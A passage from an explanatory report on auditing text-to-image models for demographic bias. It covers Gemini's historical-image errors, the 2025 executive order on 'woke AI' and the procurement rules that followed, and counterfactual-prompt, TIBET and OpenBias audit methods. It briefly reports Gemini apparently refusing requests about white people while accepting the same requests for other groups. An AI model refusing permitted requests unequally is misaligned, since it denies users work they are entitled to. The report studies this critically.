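| Plain | 64.9% | 19.0% |
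| With "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| With "irrespective of their skin color or races" | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| "Diverse" instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 15.0% |
| "Irrespective" instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4% |

Each instruction lowered accuracy by more than eight percentage points and raised the excess from about 1.3 groups per picture to two or slightly more. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other. With DALL·E 3, the instructions increased the number of racial groups in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in almost two thirds of those.

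The study's headline figure is much larger, a 181.66% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity. It averages four percentage increases for DALL·E 3, two for race (50% and 63%) and two for gender (309% and 305%). The gender figures are so high mainly because the excess started at only 5.2%. One of the two sets of gender results is also identical to a set for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error. The race results are therefore the better guide.

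Pictures from the plain prompts also did badly, scoring less than 71% on average. A picture showing only Black people would score 71% for an event where everyone was white, because it correctly leaves out the five other groups. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting may have affected DALL·E 3's results, but Stable Diffusion does no rewriting and scored about the same. Some of the shortfall probably comes from FairFace, since every misread face can add a group that the picture does not show. Such errors affect pictures made with and without the instruction, so they matter less for the comparison.

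Wan and colleagues then had a language model identify who took part before it wrote the image prompt. When the language model worked from Wikipedia passages, DALL·E 3 was more accurate than with the plain prompt, even with the diversity instruction still in place. Telling the language model to think step by step was less reliable. It could infer that only men had been involved and then plan how to change that in the image.

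The improvement from Wikipedia is probably overstated, because the reference answers came from the same kind of search. All the test cases were historical, so the study does not show whether a model with this fix would still generate diverse people when asked for images of firefighters.

### Ideology, a crude fix, or two bad defaults

Critics said the images revealed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while defenders saw an imperfect attempt made in good faith, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*.

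Whatever Google's motives, the critics have a good point that the company chose what users' pictures should show and applied that choice even where it contradicted plain facts. If Gemini also refused requests for white people while accepting the same requests for other groups, it treated users' requests unequally. The evidence that Google meant to falsify history is weaker, since a general instruction with no exceptions would produce the same images of Vikings.

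People who saw Gemini's correction as a crude fix could point to years of audits showing that the underlying skew was real. Wan and colleagues share this view and blame "one-for-all" interventions that developers apply without considering the context. Their experiment supports them on historical prompts, where adding facts restored the lost accuracy. Adding facts does not help with prompts that have no factual answer, such as a request for a group of firefighters, where a developer still has to decide how many should be women.

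A third position rejects both the uncorrected default and the corrected one. Balestri, whose 2026 audit of Google and OpenAI models appears earlier, argues that no default is neutral and that the output for a prompt such as "a person" only reflects each developer's data and tuning. If so, removing Google's correction would have replaced one set of choices with another. The argument is persuasive for "a person" but not for the Founding Fathers, because a picture of them can be checked against the historical record. Balestri calls for developers to disclose their models' tendencies and give users more control, which would also address part of the critics' complaint.

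### The 2025 executive order and federal contracts

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its opening section cites a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. No company is named, but the examples match the complaints about Gemini. The order attributes the errors to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, whereas Raghavan had described a failure to allow for exceptions.

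The order also mentions "another AI model" that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. Fox Business had run a headline about Gemini doing this, so the two examples may come from the same product.

Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to prioritise historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. With similar disclosure in 2022, DALL·E 2's users would not have had to infer OpenAI's edits from the words on generated signs.

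Although the order opens by discussing images, it defines a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses, so its binding rules concern text. It also condemns the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" without giving a baseline for detecting it. The historical record can serve as a baseline for the Founding Fathers, but it is unclear what an unmanipulated output would be for a firefighter or a chief executive. OpenAI's filter for violent and sexual images had unintentionally made a model depict chief executives as men more often.

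On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary card for the model or system, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They can also ask for more, including descriptions of safety filters and the results of bias tests. For image generators, agencies need only draw on this guidance "where practicable". The memo expires after two years unless the office decides otherwise.

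Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and largely spares existing contracts. She pointed out that agencies were still using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, although her organisation and others had warned that it was neither objective nor neutral. Hickok is a party to that dispute, but her example raises a fair question about whether the government applies its standard evenly.

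The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, published a draft AI clause on 6 March 2026 and a revision on 17 June, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objections, and that the term "unbiased AI principles" was one of the disputed points.

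GSA mostly dropped the term from the version that took effect on 19 October, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time.

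The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October it issued templates for writing the order's principles into contracts, and that its branches can adapt these templates to each purchase. Two major federal buyers have therefore entered December 2026 with different contract language for the same order. Neither the order nor Vought's memo calls for counting who appears in generated pictures, so that work still falls mainly to outside auditors.

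### Google and OpenAI models on plain prompts

In Balestri's audit, nearly everyone in the pictures looked white, but women made up 94% of the people from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 29% of those from GPT Image 1.5. GPT's results depended heavily on a single word in the prompt, which these totals don't show. The table gives the share of people the software labelled as women in 400 pictures per prompt from each model.

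| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

An auditor would conclude that GPT hardly ever shows women if the only prompt tested was "a human being", but that it favours them if the only prompt was "someone". DeepFace labelled the images by gender, and its errors on women would have to be extraordinarily large to explain the difference. Even if it had recognised only one in ten of the women in the "a human being" images, the true share of women would have been about 8%.

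DeepFace labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian. Among GPT's 1,600, it labelled 38 as Black and six as Asian. About 92% of GPT's people fell into the two lightest Fitzpatrick skin types, compared with about 55% of Gemini's, though makeup may account for some of that difference. Both models also generated young people by default, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

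In Balestri's audit, two years after users complained that Gemini avoided showing white people, a Google model showed almost only white people. This does not prove that Google reversed its correction, because Balestri tested a different model through the developer interface, and the consumer app may edit prompts before the model receives them. He suggests that Gemini shows so many women because Google overcorrected for an earlier default toward men. The audit did not test this, and the racial results make a general diversity correction less plausible, since it would presumably have affected race as well.

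### Photos, storyboards and comics

Most audits prompt a model for a photo of one person. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) compared photos with storyboards and four-panel comics. They used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean. Each prompt describes two people without saying which one did something. In one, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a taxi with an app, and one of them is struggling. They classed a picture as biased if it showed the grandfather struggling, counter-biased if it showed the grandson struggling, and neutral if a viewer could not tell.

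Four of the researchers labelled about 2,400 pictures from six models, with one researcher labelling each picture. In a pilot on 390 pictures, their labels had agreed almost perfectly. For the four commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, 25.9% of the photos were biased. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. It was also 7.2 points higher on average for Korean prompts than for English ones. The two open models, FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL, produced neutral pictures 93.6% of the time, but mainly because they failed to follow the prompts.

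Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes, but judging by their own figures, much of the increase may have a different explanation. The table averages their results over the four commercial models and both languages, so its totals differ slightly from those they report. The last column leaves out the neutral pictures.

| Format | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased share of non-neutral pictures |
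|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% | 70% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% | 54% |

A photo can show two people looking at a phone without revealing who is confused, but a comic usually has to show who is. Comics therefore followed the stereotype more often than photos did, but the share that went against it increased even more. Among comics that made the roles clear, 54% followed the stereotype, which is close enough to an even split that chance could explain the difference. The comparison with photos is imperfect because the prompts that produced clear roles in photos may have been the ones with the strongest stereotypes. Still, the results give little reason to think that the models lean further towards stereotypes when they draw comics. Readers would nevertheless see more stereotyped stories, which matters if the harm comes from repeated exposure.

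Some comics seemed to include explicit corrections of their own stereotypes. One included a line saying that people eat vegetables whatever their body shape, and another ended with an unfriendly Christian neighbour making peace with a Buddhist one. Park and colleagues suspect that safety training causes these corrections, and they warn that a moral at the end does not remove the stereotyped details in the drawings.

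The labels can also miss bias in how a story explains what happened. In one prompt, an optometrist and a truck driver agree to raise money for their church, and one of them turns out to be no help. Comics that gave this role to the truck driver showed him as confused or incompetent, while comics that gave it to the optometrist used a busy schedule as the reason. The optometrist comics count as counter-biased, even though they make excuses for the person with the more prestigious job. Park and colleagues did not count how often this happened, so the table may overstate how many comics went against a stereotype.

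## Swapping one word: how discrimination testing led to counterfactual prompts

Testing the complaint about Gemini's refusals required requests that differed only in the group named. Civil rights groups and economists had used such comparisons for decades before image generators existed, to detect discrimination by landlords and employers. Counterfactual prompts apply the same idea to image generators. They also remove much of the guesswork from labelling generated faces, because the auditor has already chosen whom each picture should show.

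### Testers, résumés and names

In a paired housing test, two people with similar incomes and needs ask about the same flat. One might be Black and the other white, and each records what the agent offers. One pair proves little, because the agent may have been busier during one visit. Researchers therefore look for a pattern over many pairs. Fair housing groups in the United States used the method after Congress outlawed housing discrimination in 1968, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development ran a national study with it in 1977.

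Two testers inevitably differ in more than race, and they know what the test is for. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan raised both problems in their 2004 study of hiring, which replaced the testers with invented résumés. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, each with a randomly assigned name that sounded either Black or white. About 9.7% of the résumés with white names led to a callback, compared with 6.5% of those with Black names. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) describe the same gap as 50% more callbacks for white names, and add that a better résumé helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names.

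The test works only if employers read the names as the researchers intend. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) describes how Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names from birth records and then surveyed people about them. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American names but which respondents did not see that way.

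Latanya Sweeney used names from the résumé study in her 2013 test of online adverts, so the study's influence on her work is documented. On one of the two websites she tested, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record.

Researchers also used the names to test language software. Caliskan and her co-authors included them in their 2017 association test for word embeddings, and Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad took names from that paper for a 2018 test. They wrote simple sentences about people's feelings, swapped the name or the gender word, and compared the scores from more than 200 programs that rate emotion in text. Most programs gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one race or gender, usually by a small margin.

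### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and three co-authors turned a similar comparison into a formal definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). It applies to software that makes predictions about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Let $a$ be the person's protected attribute, such as gender, $a'$ a different value of it, and $x$ the person's other recorded features. Let $u$ stand for background facts that neither $a$ nor $x$ causes. As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) sets out the definition, a predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction $y$,

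$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{a}(u) = y \mid x, a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{a'}(u) = y \mid x, a\big)$$

The left side is the probability of a prediction for the actual person, and the right side is the probability of that same prediction if the person had belonged to the other group.

Calculating the right side requires a model of what causes what, because gender influences other features of a person's life. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) uses the example of whether a 27-year-old man with a 60% chance of a loan would have had the same chance had he been a woman. As a woman, he might have had a different income, so changing only the gender on his application is not enough. Researchers also dispute how much the definition adds. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that it largely reduces to giving each group the same rate of favourable decisions, and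 *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that.

Mossé and colleagues point out that résumé tests and counterfactual fairness both assume that someone suffers discrimination only if the protected attribute caused the worse treatment. This similarity doesn't prove that one led to the other, and the mathematics of counterfactual fairness comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models.

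An image auditor's task is easier in one respect, because a prompt has no life history and anyone can change one word of it. But equal outputs can't be the goal, because a model that returned the same picture for "a man" and "a woman" would not be following the prompt. The auditor can only measure what else changes with the word, and then must argue which of those changes matter.

### Measuring what one word changes

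A counterfactual prompt audit measures the average difference in an image feature between prompts that differ in one attribute. Let $G(p, s)$ be the image that a model generates from prompt $p$ and seed $s$, and let $f$ be 1 if the feature appears in it and 0 if not. Over $n$ pairs of prompts, the difference is

$$\Delta_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f\big(G(p_i^{\text{woman}}, s_i)\big) - f\big(G(p_i^{\text{man}}, s_i)\big)\Big]$$

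If helmets appear in 60% of the images of women and 90% of the images of men, $\Delta_f$ is −0.30, or −30 percentage points.

The formula gives both images in a pair the same seed. With separate seeds the average would come out the same in the long run, but it would be noisier. Two images that start from the same noise often share a composition, so some of the chance variation cancels. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the feature and $\rho$ its correlation within pairs, the standard error of the difference is

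$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

For a feature that appears in half of the images, 100 pairs with separate seeds give a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. With shared seeds and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to 4.5 points, which would otherwise take 250 pairs.

Using the same seed for two prompts does not keep the rest of the image the same. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) note in *Probing and Mitigating Intersectional Social Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* that even a minor change to a prompt can alter the background. A different background in one pair of images is therefore weak evidence about the effect of gender, since any rewording might have caused it. Averaging over many seeds helps, and so would a control swap that should make no difference, such as "person" for "human being". But even this swap may not be neutral,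 since those two phrases produced very different shares of women in Balestri's results for GPT Image 1.5. Commercial products are harder to audit if auditors cannot set the seed, or if the product rewrites prompts that differ by one word into prompts that differ by whole sentences.

Adding a neutral prompt shows whether the model's default images are closer to its images of men or of women. In an invented example, an auditor runs the prompt "a person who works as a firefighter" with 100 seeds, reuses the same seeds after replacing "a person" with "a man" and then "a woman", and counts four features in the images.

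| Feature | "person" | "man" | "woman" | Woman minus man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a helmet | 84 | 88 | 61 | −27 |
| Holding a hose or axe | 57 | 63 | 35 | −28 |
| Flames or smoke in view | 71 | 69 | 48 | −21 |
| Smiling at the camera | 18 | 12 | 44 | +32 |

The neutral set differs from the "man" set by an average of 4.5 points and from the "woman" set by 23.5, so it is much closer to the men. This could be because most of the neutral images show men. If 85 of them do, and the model depicts each gender the same way whether or not the prompt names it, the neutral set should contain 0.85 × 88 + 0.15 × 61, or about 84 helmets, which matches the table. The same calculation gives 59 images with tools, 66 with flames and 17 with smiles, all within sampling error of the counts. In that case the resemblance follows from who appears in the images and is not a separate bias. The last column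 shows that the women pose while the men fight fires, which a count of men and women would miss.

### Clothing

Cho and colleagues had noticed skirts on women and suits on men when they swapped gender words in job prompts. *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) focused on such differences. Its prompts began with "A woman" or "A man", followed by one of 16 everyday scenes, such as "riding a bike". The researchers ran these on DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and CogView2, another openly available model, with five images per prompt. For each of 15 items of clothing, three crowdworkers answered whether they saw a person wearing it, without having to guess anyone's gender from a picture.

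The researchers took the difference in frequency between women and men for each item, ignored its sign, and averaged over the items, so a score of 0 means no difference. They then repeated the test with the item in the prompt, as in "A man in boots standing on a skateboard".

| Model | Clothing not in the prompt | Clothing in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
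| Stable Diffusion | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The first column is weak evidence for ranking the models. Each score is based on 80 images per gender, and a model with no real differences could still score around 0.03 by chance. CogView2 also scored low partly because its pictures were poor and showed few recognisable items. The results for particular clothes are more informative. Dresses and skirts appeared more often on women, and suits, shirts and slacks more often on men. Jeans appeared more often on women in DALL·E 2 but more often on men in Stable Diffusion, so not every difference follows a common stereotype.

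When the prompt named the clothing, all three models failed to put men in dresses, and CogView2 and Stable Diffusion struggled to put women in ties. Zhang and colleagues call their results "differences" instead of "bias", because they don't assume that men and women should dress alike. That caution suits the first test, but users have a clearer complaint about the second, where the images followed the stereotype instead of the prompt.

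To avoid hiring annotators for every new model, the team trained software to recognise each item. They trained it only on written sentences, relying on CLIP to place words and pictures in the same space. The software put the six scores in the table in the same order as the crowdworkers did, but it was much less reliable at ranking individual items, especially for DALL·E 2 when the prompt named the clothing.

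### Objects and layout

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) extended the comparison to the whole image. They collected photo captions that mentioned a "person" or "people" and replaced the word with "woman" or "man" (or the plural). They also had ChatGPT write sentences about professions and added "female" or "male" before the job title. This gave nearly 73,000 sets of three prompts, which they ran through three versions of Stable Diffusion, using the same seed within each set.

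Their references include earlier audits of image generators, such as DALL-EVAL, but no work on résumé tests or counterfactual fairness, so the similarity to those methods again does not show that they influenced the work.

The neutral images were closer to the masculine ones than to the feminine ones in every version and every collection of prompts. On one measure of visual similarity, neutral and masculine images from version 1.4 scored 0.576, against 0.543 for neutral and feminine images. On a measure of layout, which compares the structure of two pictures point by point, the scores were 0.543 and 0.516. The gaps were small, but they also appeared when the researchers generated 1,000 sets from a single prompt about someone watching falling balloons.

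As in the firefighter example, if neutral prompts mostly produce men, that would be enough to explain this. Wu and colleagues did not count the men and women in the neutral images, so they cannot distinguish that explanation from a difference in how the model builds the scene.

They did find the same lean before the model generated anything. In version 1.4, the text embedding of the neutral prompt had a similarity of 0.931 to the masculine prompt and 0.909 to the feminine one. They conclude that the bias originates in the text encoder. The evidence is suggestive, but in versions 2.0 and 2.1, which use a different encoder, the gap between the embeddings was only 0.002, while the gap between the images was slightly larger than in version 1.4. Similarity scores from different encoders are hard to compare, so a better test would be to remove the lean from the embeddings and see whether the images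 change.

Wu and colleagues used software to detect objects in the images, then calculated the share of each object's appearances that came from masculine prompts, adjusted for the number of prompts. A score of 1 means the object appeared only with masculine prompts, and 0 means only with feminine ones. In one collection, "baseball team" scored 0.91, "meal" 0.25 and "family" 0.11. Some labels are evidently wrong. "Cocktail dress" scored 1 in another collection, but the models in the clothing audit could hardly produce a man in a dress, so the software had probably mislabelled something else.

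Objects named in the prompt, such as a guitar, mostly appeared at similar rates for both genders. The significant differences were in what the model added to complete the scene. For example, it may add a basket to a picnic or grass to an outdoor scene. Wu and colleagues therefore advise users to name the objects they want. This would help someone who wants a woman at a workbench with tools, but not someone who leaves the setting open and gets an image of a woman in a kitchen.

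In their survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (2024), the same three researchers distinguish "context-to-gender" bias, where a neutral prompt favours one gender, from "gender-to-context" bias, where the gender word changes the surroundings. Most of the studies they list measure context-to-gender bias. Only a few use counterfactual prompts, including DALL-EVAL, their own study and TIBET, which looks for biases not listed in advance.

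### Generated images as test material

Howard and colleagues used counterfactual prompts to make pictures for testing other models. They tested six vision-language models, which match pictures with text and can search a collection for "a construction worker". Real photos are hard to use for this because photos of a Black woman and a white man at work also differ in pose, lighting and much else. The researchers cite counterfactual examples in language research as a precedent.

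Howard and colleagues wrote captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" and varied the race, gender or physical description. Wu and colleagues had treated changes in the surroundings as their finding, but Howard and colleagues treated them as an error to remove. To keep the rest of the picture stable, they made the images in a set share a seed and some of the internal maps that connect each word to a region of the picture. They generated 100 candidates per caption and filtered out the bad ones, which left 170,832 image-text pairs.

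All six models returned a skewed mix of people for neutral job titles. An earlier version of the study, *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023), shows why it matters to look at race and gender together. For "doctor", one model strongly favoured white men, while another favoured Indian and Middle Eastern men. Counting by gender alone would have made the two models look much alike.

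The test pictures can carry the image generator's own biases. In a check before filtering, 12 of 100 pictures meant to show Middle Eastern women failed to show a woman, while all 100 meant to show Middle Eastern men showed a man. The filters also relied on CLIP, one of the six models being tested. CLIP ranked as one of the two least skewed models, and the filtering may have helped it by keeping pictures it recognised easily.

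### Whether gender and race can change alone

All these comparisons assume that an auditor can change gender or race without changing anything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption rests on a mistaken view of what such categories are. A causal model treats sex as a trait of a person that causes other things, such as the choice of a university department. The model must also be modular, meaning that a researcher can change one cause while the others work as before.

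Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the problem. Sunday Mass and belief in the Pope's authority are part of what being Catholic is, not effects of some separate trait. One person can skip Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, the category would have changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex works in a similar way. The perception of mathematics as a male subject is part of what being a man or a woman means in society, so no "sex on its own" remains once a researcher has held such things constant. They extend the criticism to most interpretations of résumé tests.

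Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, also argues that calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so a measured difference alone cannot establish discrimination. Establishing it also requires an account of what the category means in society and a moral theory of fair treatment.

Neither paper is about image generators, but the objection applies to them too. Suppose an audit finds more children in pictures of women than in pictures of men. If caring for children is part of what "woman" means in a society, the auditor has not isolated gender from everything else. Even if the auditor required identical scenes, viewers could still interpret a woman holding a baby differently from a man holding the same baby.

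Weinberger offers the best reply for this kind of audit. He argues that a résumé test changes a signal of race, the name, rather than race itself. The tester replaces the name with one the applicant would probably have had as a member of another group. Weinberger compares this to an art dealer who cannot turn a forgery into an original, but could list an original as a forgery and see how far the offers fall. This test works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention, as long as the label is normally a reliable guide to authenticity.

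This reply fits prompts even better than résumés, because a generated person has no gender or race outside the picture for anyone to change. The auditor changes a word and measures how the model's output changes. This is a real causal effect, and the auditor can measure it without a theory of what gender is. But it is narrower than the phrase "the effect of gender" suggests. To call the extra children a harmful stereotype, the auditor still has to make the argument about social meaning that Kohler-Hausmann asks for.

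Mossé and colleagues offer a different reply. They treat race as a summary of many lower-level facts, including appearance, ancestry and social position, and compare it with colour. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, "red" explains its behaviour, even though every red object is also a particular shade, such as crimson. Nobody can change the colour without changing the shade, but this doesn't matter as long as all shades of red have the same effect. Likewise, changing race always means changing some of the facts that make it up, and researchers must state which ones. This allows others to challenge their assumptions, but it does not show that a name or a single word is a good stand-in for the rest of those facts.

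### What else the word carries

A swapped word can also bring in meanings unrelated to the attribute. Critics of résumé tests have long objected that distinctively Black names may suggest a poorer background as well as race. In prompts, "Black" and "white" are also colours, which might affect the clothes or the lighting, and "man" can mean people in general. Zhang and colleagues use "women nurses" rather than "female nurses" because "female" has biological overtones. Wu and colleagues used "woman" in their photo captions but "female" in their profession prompts, so the two sets did not test quite the same change. Ungless and her co-authors suspected that the word "gender" had a similar side effect when even their "cisgender" prompts produced some nudity.

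Swaps in job prompts have another problem, because captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. "A female mechanic" therefore appears more often in training captions than "a male mechanic", perhaps because of articles about women in the trade. Some of the difference between the generated pictures may come from the kinds of photo each caption accompanies, and a one-word swap cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the gender.

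Auditors can test for these problems by repeating the swap with other words for the same attribute. This follows from Mossé and colleagues' condition that different ways of making the same change should have the same effect. If "woman", "lady" and a woman's name all produce a smiling firefighter without the hose, gender is the most plausible common cause. If only "lady" does, the audit has probably measured the effect of the word's old-fashioned tone.

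## TIBET and the automatic search for unlisted biases

Most audits described so far tested a bias that their designers had already thought of. The clothing audit, for example, compared women and men on 15 items that Zhang and colleagues had chosen, so it would have missed a difference in facial expression. Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023) set out to remove this limit in *TIBET*. They also objected to applying one fixed list of biases to every prompt, because a bias that matters for one prompt may be irrelevant to another, and averaging over many prompts can hide it. Their tool has a language model suggest "bias axes" for each prompt, which are dimensions along which the images might be skewed, such as gender, religion or wealth.

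### From one prompt to a severity score

Chinchure and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a conference poster with the prompt "An old man at a church". The language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, proposed seven axes: physical appearance, culture, gender, race, religion, socioeconomic status and disability. It then wrote counterfactual prompts for each axis. The disability prompts included an old man using a wheelchair and another with a hearing aid. The appearance prompts included a "fit and strong" old man and a less sensible "middle-aged looking old man".

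Stable Diffusion generated 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual. MiniGPT-v2, a model that answers questions about pictures, captioned each image and answered the same questions about details such as the person's gender and ethnicity. Software then collected the words in the answers, merged synonyms, and divided each word's count by the number of images. These words are the "concepts" that TIBET compares, and nobody has to list them beforehand. POSE, an audit covered in the next section, also uses such an open vocabulary.

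Let $w_c$ be the frequency of concept $c$ in the original images and $w'_c$ its frequency in the images for one counterfactual. The Concept Association Score is

$$CAS = \frac{\sum_c \min(w_c, w'_c)}{\sum_c \max(w_c, w'_c)}$$

The score is 1 if both sets contain the same concepts equally often and 0 if they share none. For example, if "man" had a frequency of 1 in both sets, and "wheelchair" had a frequency of 0 in one and 1 in the other, the score would be 1/2.

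An axis with $K$ counterfactuals has $K$ such scores. TIBET takes their mean absolute deviation, the distance measure described earlier, and rescales it:

$$MAD = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|CAS_i - \overline{CAS}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{severity} = \sqrt{\frac{MAD}{MAD_{\max}}}$$

Here $MAD_{\max}$ is the deviation when one counterfactual scores 1 and the others score 0. The severity is 1 in that case, and 0 if the original images resemble every counterfactual equally. The square root inflates small differences. Two counterfactuals with scores of 0.40 and 0.36 have a deviation of 0.02, against a maximum of 0.5, so the severity is 0.2. Random variation between sets of 48 images could account for part of such a score.

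The measure can also miss a bias. Suppose an image model shows every philosopher as an ancient Greek, and the language model suggests a Chinese, a Nigerian and a Peruvian philosopher as counterfactuals. If the original images are equally unlike all three, the severity is 0, although the image model has shown only one culture. The measure can also report a bias where there is none. The prompt "An old man at a church" already states the person's gender, so a high score on the gender axis might only mean that the image model followed the prompt.

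### What TIBET found and whether people agreed

For the prompt "a philosopher", Stable Diffusion 2.1 had its highest severity scores on culture, gender and facial expression. The philosophers were mostly Greek. When the prompt asked for a philosopher from an indigenous background, the model showed Native Americans, and only "man" and "serious" remained among the five most common concepts. An audit limited to gender and race would have missed the facial expressions.

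TIBET can also show how changing one attribute in a prompt affects a different attribute in the images. In images of pharmacists, naming Asia or Africa raised the ratio of men to women compared with the neutral prompt, and naming Europe lowered it.

To compare TIBET with earlier work, Chinchure and colleagues tested 11 occupations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, teachers and librarians were closer to the female counterfactual, and most of the others were closer to the male one. The ranking of the jobs had a correlation of 0.87 with the DALL-EVAL results. The average association was 0.56 for men and 0.44 for women in version 1.5, and 0.52 and 0.48 in version 2.1, which they interpret as lower bias. But in an average over all 11 jobs, those that lean towards women can offset those that lean towards men, which is the masking they had criticised in other audits. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found almost the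 same share of men in both versions.

The first of three user studies tested the proposed axes. For each of 100 prompts, crowdworkers saw ten axes, some from GPT-3.5 and the rest chosen at random, and marked those that might lead to bias. They accepted 90% of GPT-3.5's axes, but these made up only 54% of all the axes they accepted. If GPT-3.5 supplied five of the ten axes for a typical prompt, people must also have accepted about three quarters of the random ones, which makes the 90% much less impressive. GPT-3.5 did better on familiar social biases such as gender and race, supplying 87% of the accepted axes. Because the crowdworkers saw only the prompts, the study measures which biases people expect rather than which ones the images contain.

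In the second study, people rated the strength of several social biases from 1 to 5 in ten images per prompt. Their ratings correlated at 0.51 with TIBET's severity scores. When the researchers compared the images by their CLIP embeddings instead of by concepts, the correlation fell to 0.07. Many audits measure bias by the similarity of whole images, and their results may therefore not match the biases people see.

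The third study tested MiniGPT-v2, which found about 83% of the concepts that people selected. The researchers then simulated an 18% error rate in its answers, which changed the severity scores by only 13%. But they assumed that errors in different images were independent. A model that tends to misread the same kind of person would distort the scores more, as DeepFace's errors on women showed.

### OpenBias and questions drawn from captions

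TIBET needs a new set of images for every counterfactual, which takes a lot of computation. *OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by asking questions only about the images for the original prompt. The language model Llama 2 received captions from two collections of ordinary photos. For each caption, it proposed possible biases, each with a question to ask and a list of answers. A caption about a train might lead to a question about the train's colour. An image model then generated ten pictures from the caption, and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, chose an answer for each picture.

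The severity score is one minus the entropy measure described earlier, so it is 0 if all the answers are equally common and 1 if every picture has the same answer. With only ten pictures, a model equally likely to produce either of two answers would still average about 0.08 by chance.

OpenBias found skews in familiar attributes, such as children's race, and in others that a fairness audit would be unlikely to list, such as laptop brand and train colour. For gender and race, LLaVA's labels largely agreed with FairFace's. In a test with 55 people, the severity scores differed from human judgements by 0.15 on average and matched them on the direction of the bias 67% of the time.

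The uniform baseline is harder to defend here than for gender. There is no obvious reason why a model should generate equal numbers of red, blue and green trains, and the result also depends on which colours Llama 2 listed. Without counterfactual images, OpenBias also cannot distinguish a model that cannot generate a blue train from one that would if prompted.

### Prompts that skew adjusted models

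TIBET and OpenBias need someone to supply the prompts or captions, but two methods from December 2025 search for prompts that produce skewed images. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, which looks for natural-sounding prompts that do not mention gender but still produce images of mostly men or mostly women.

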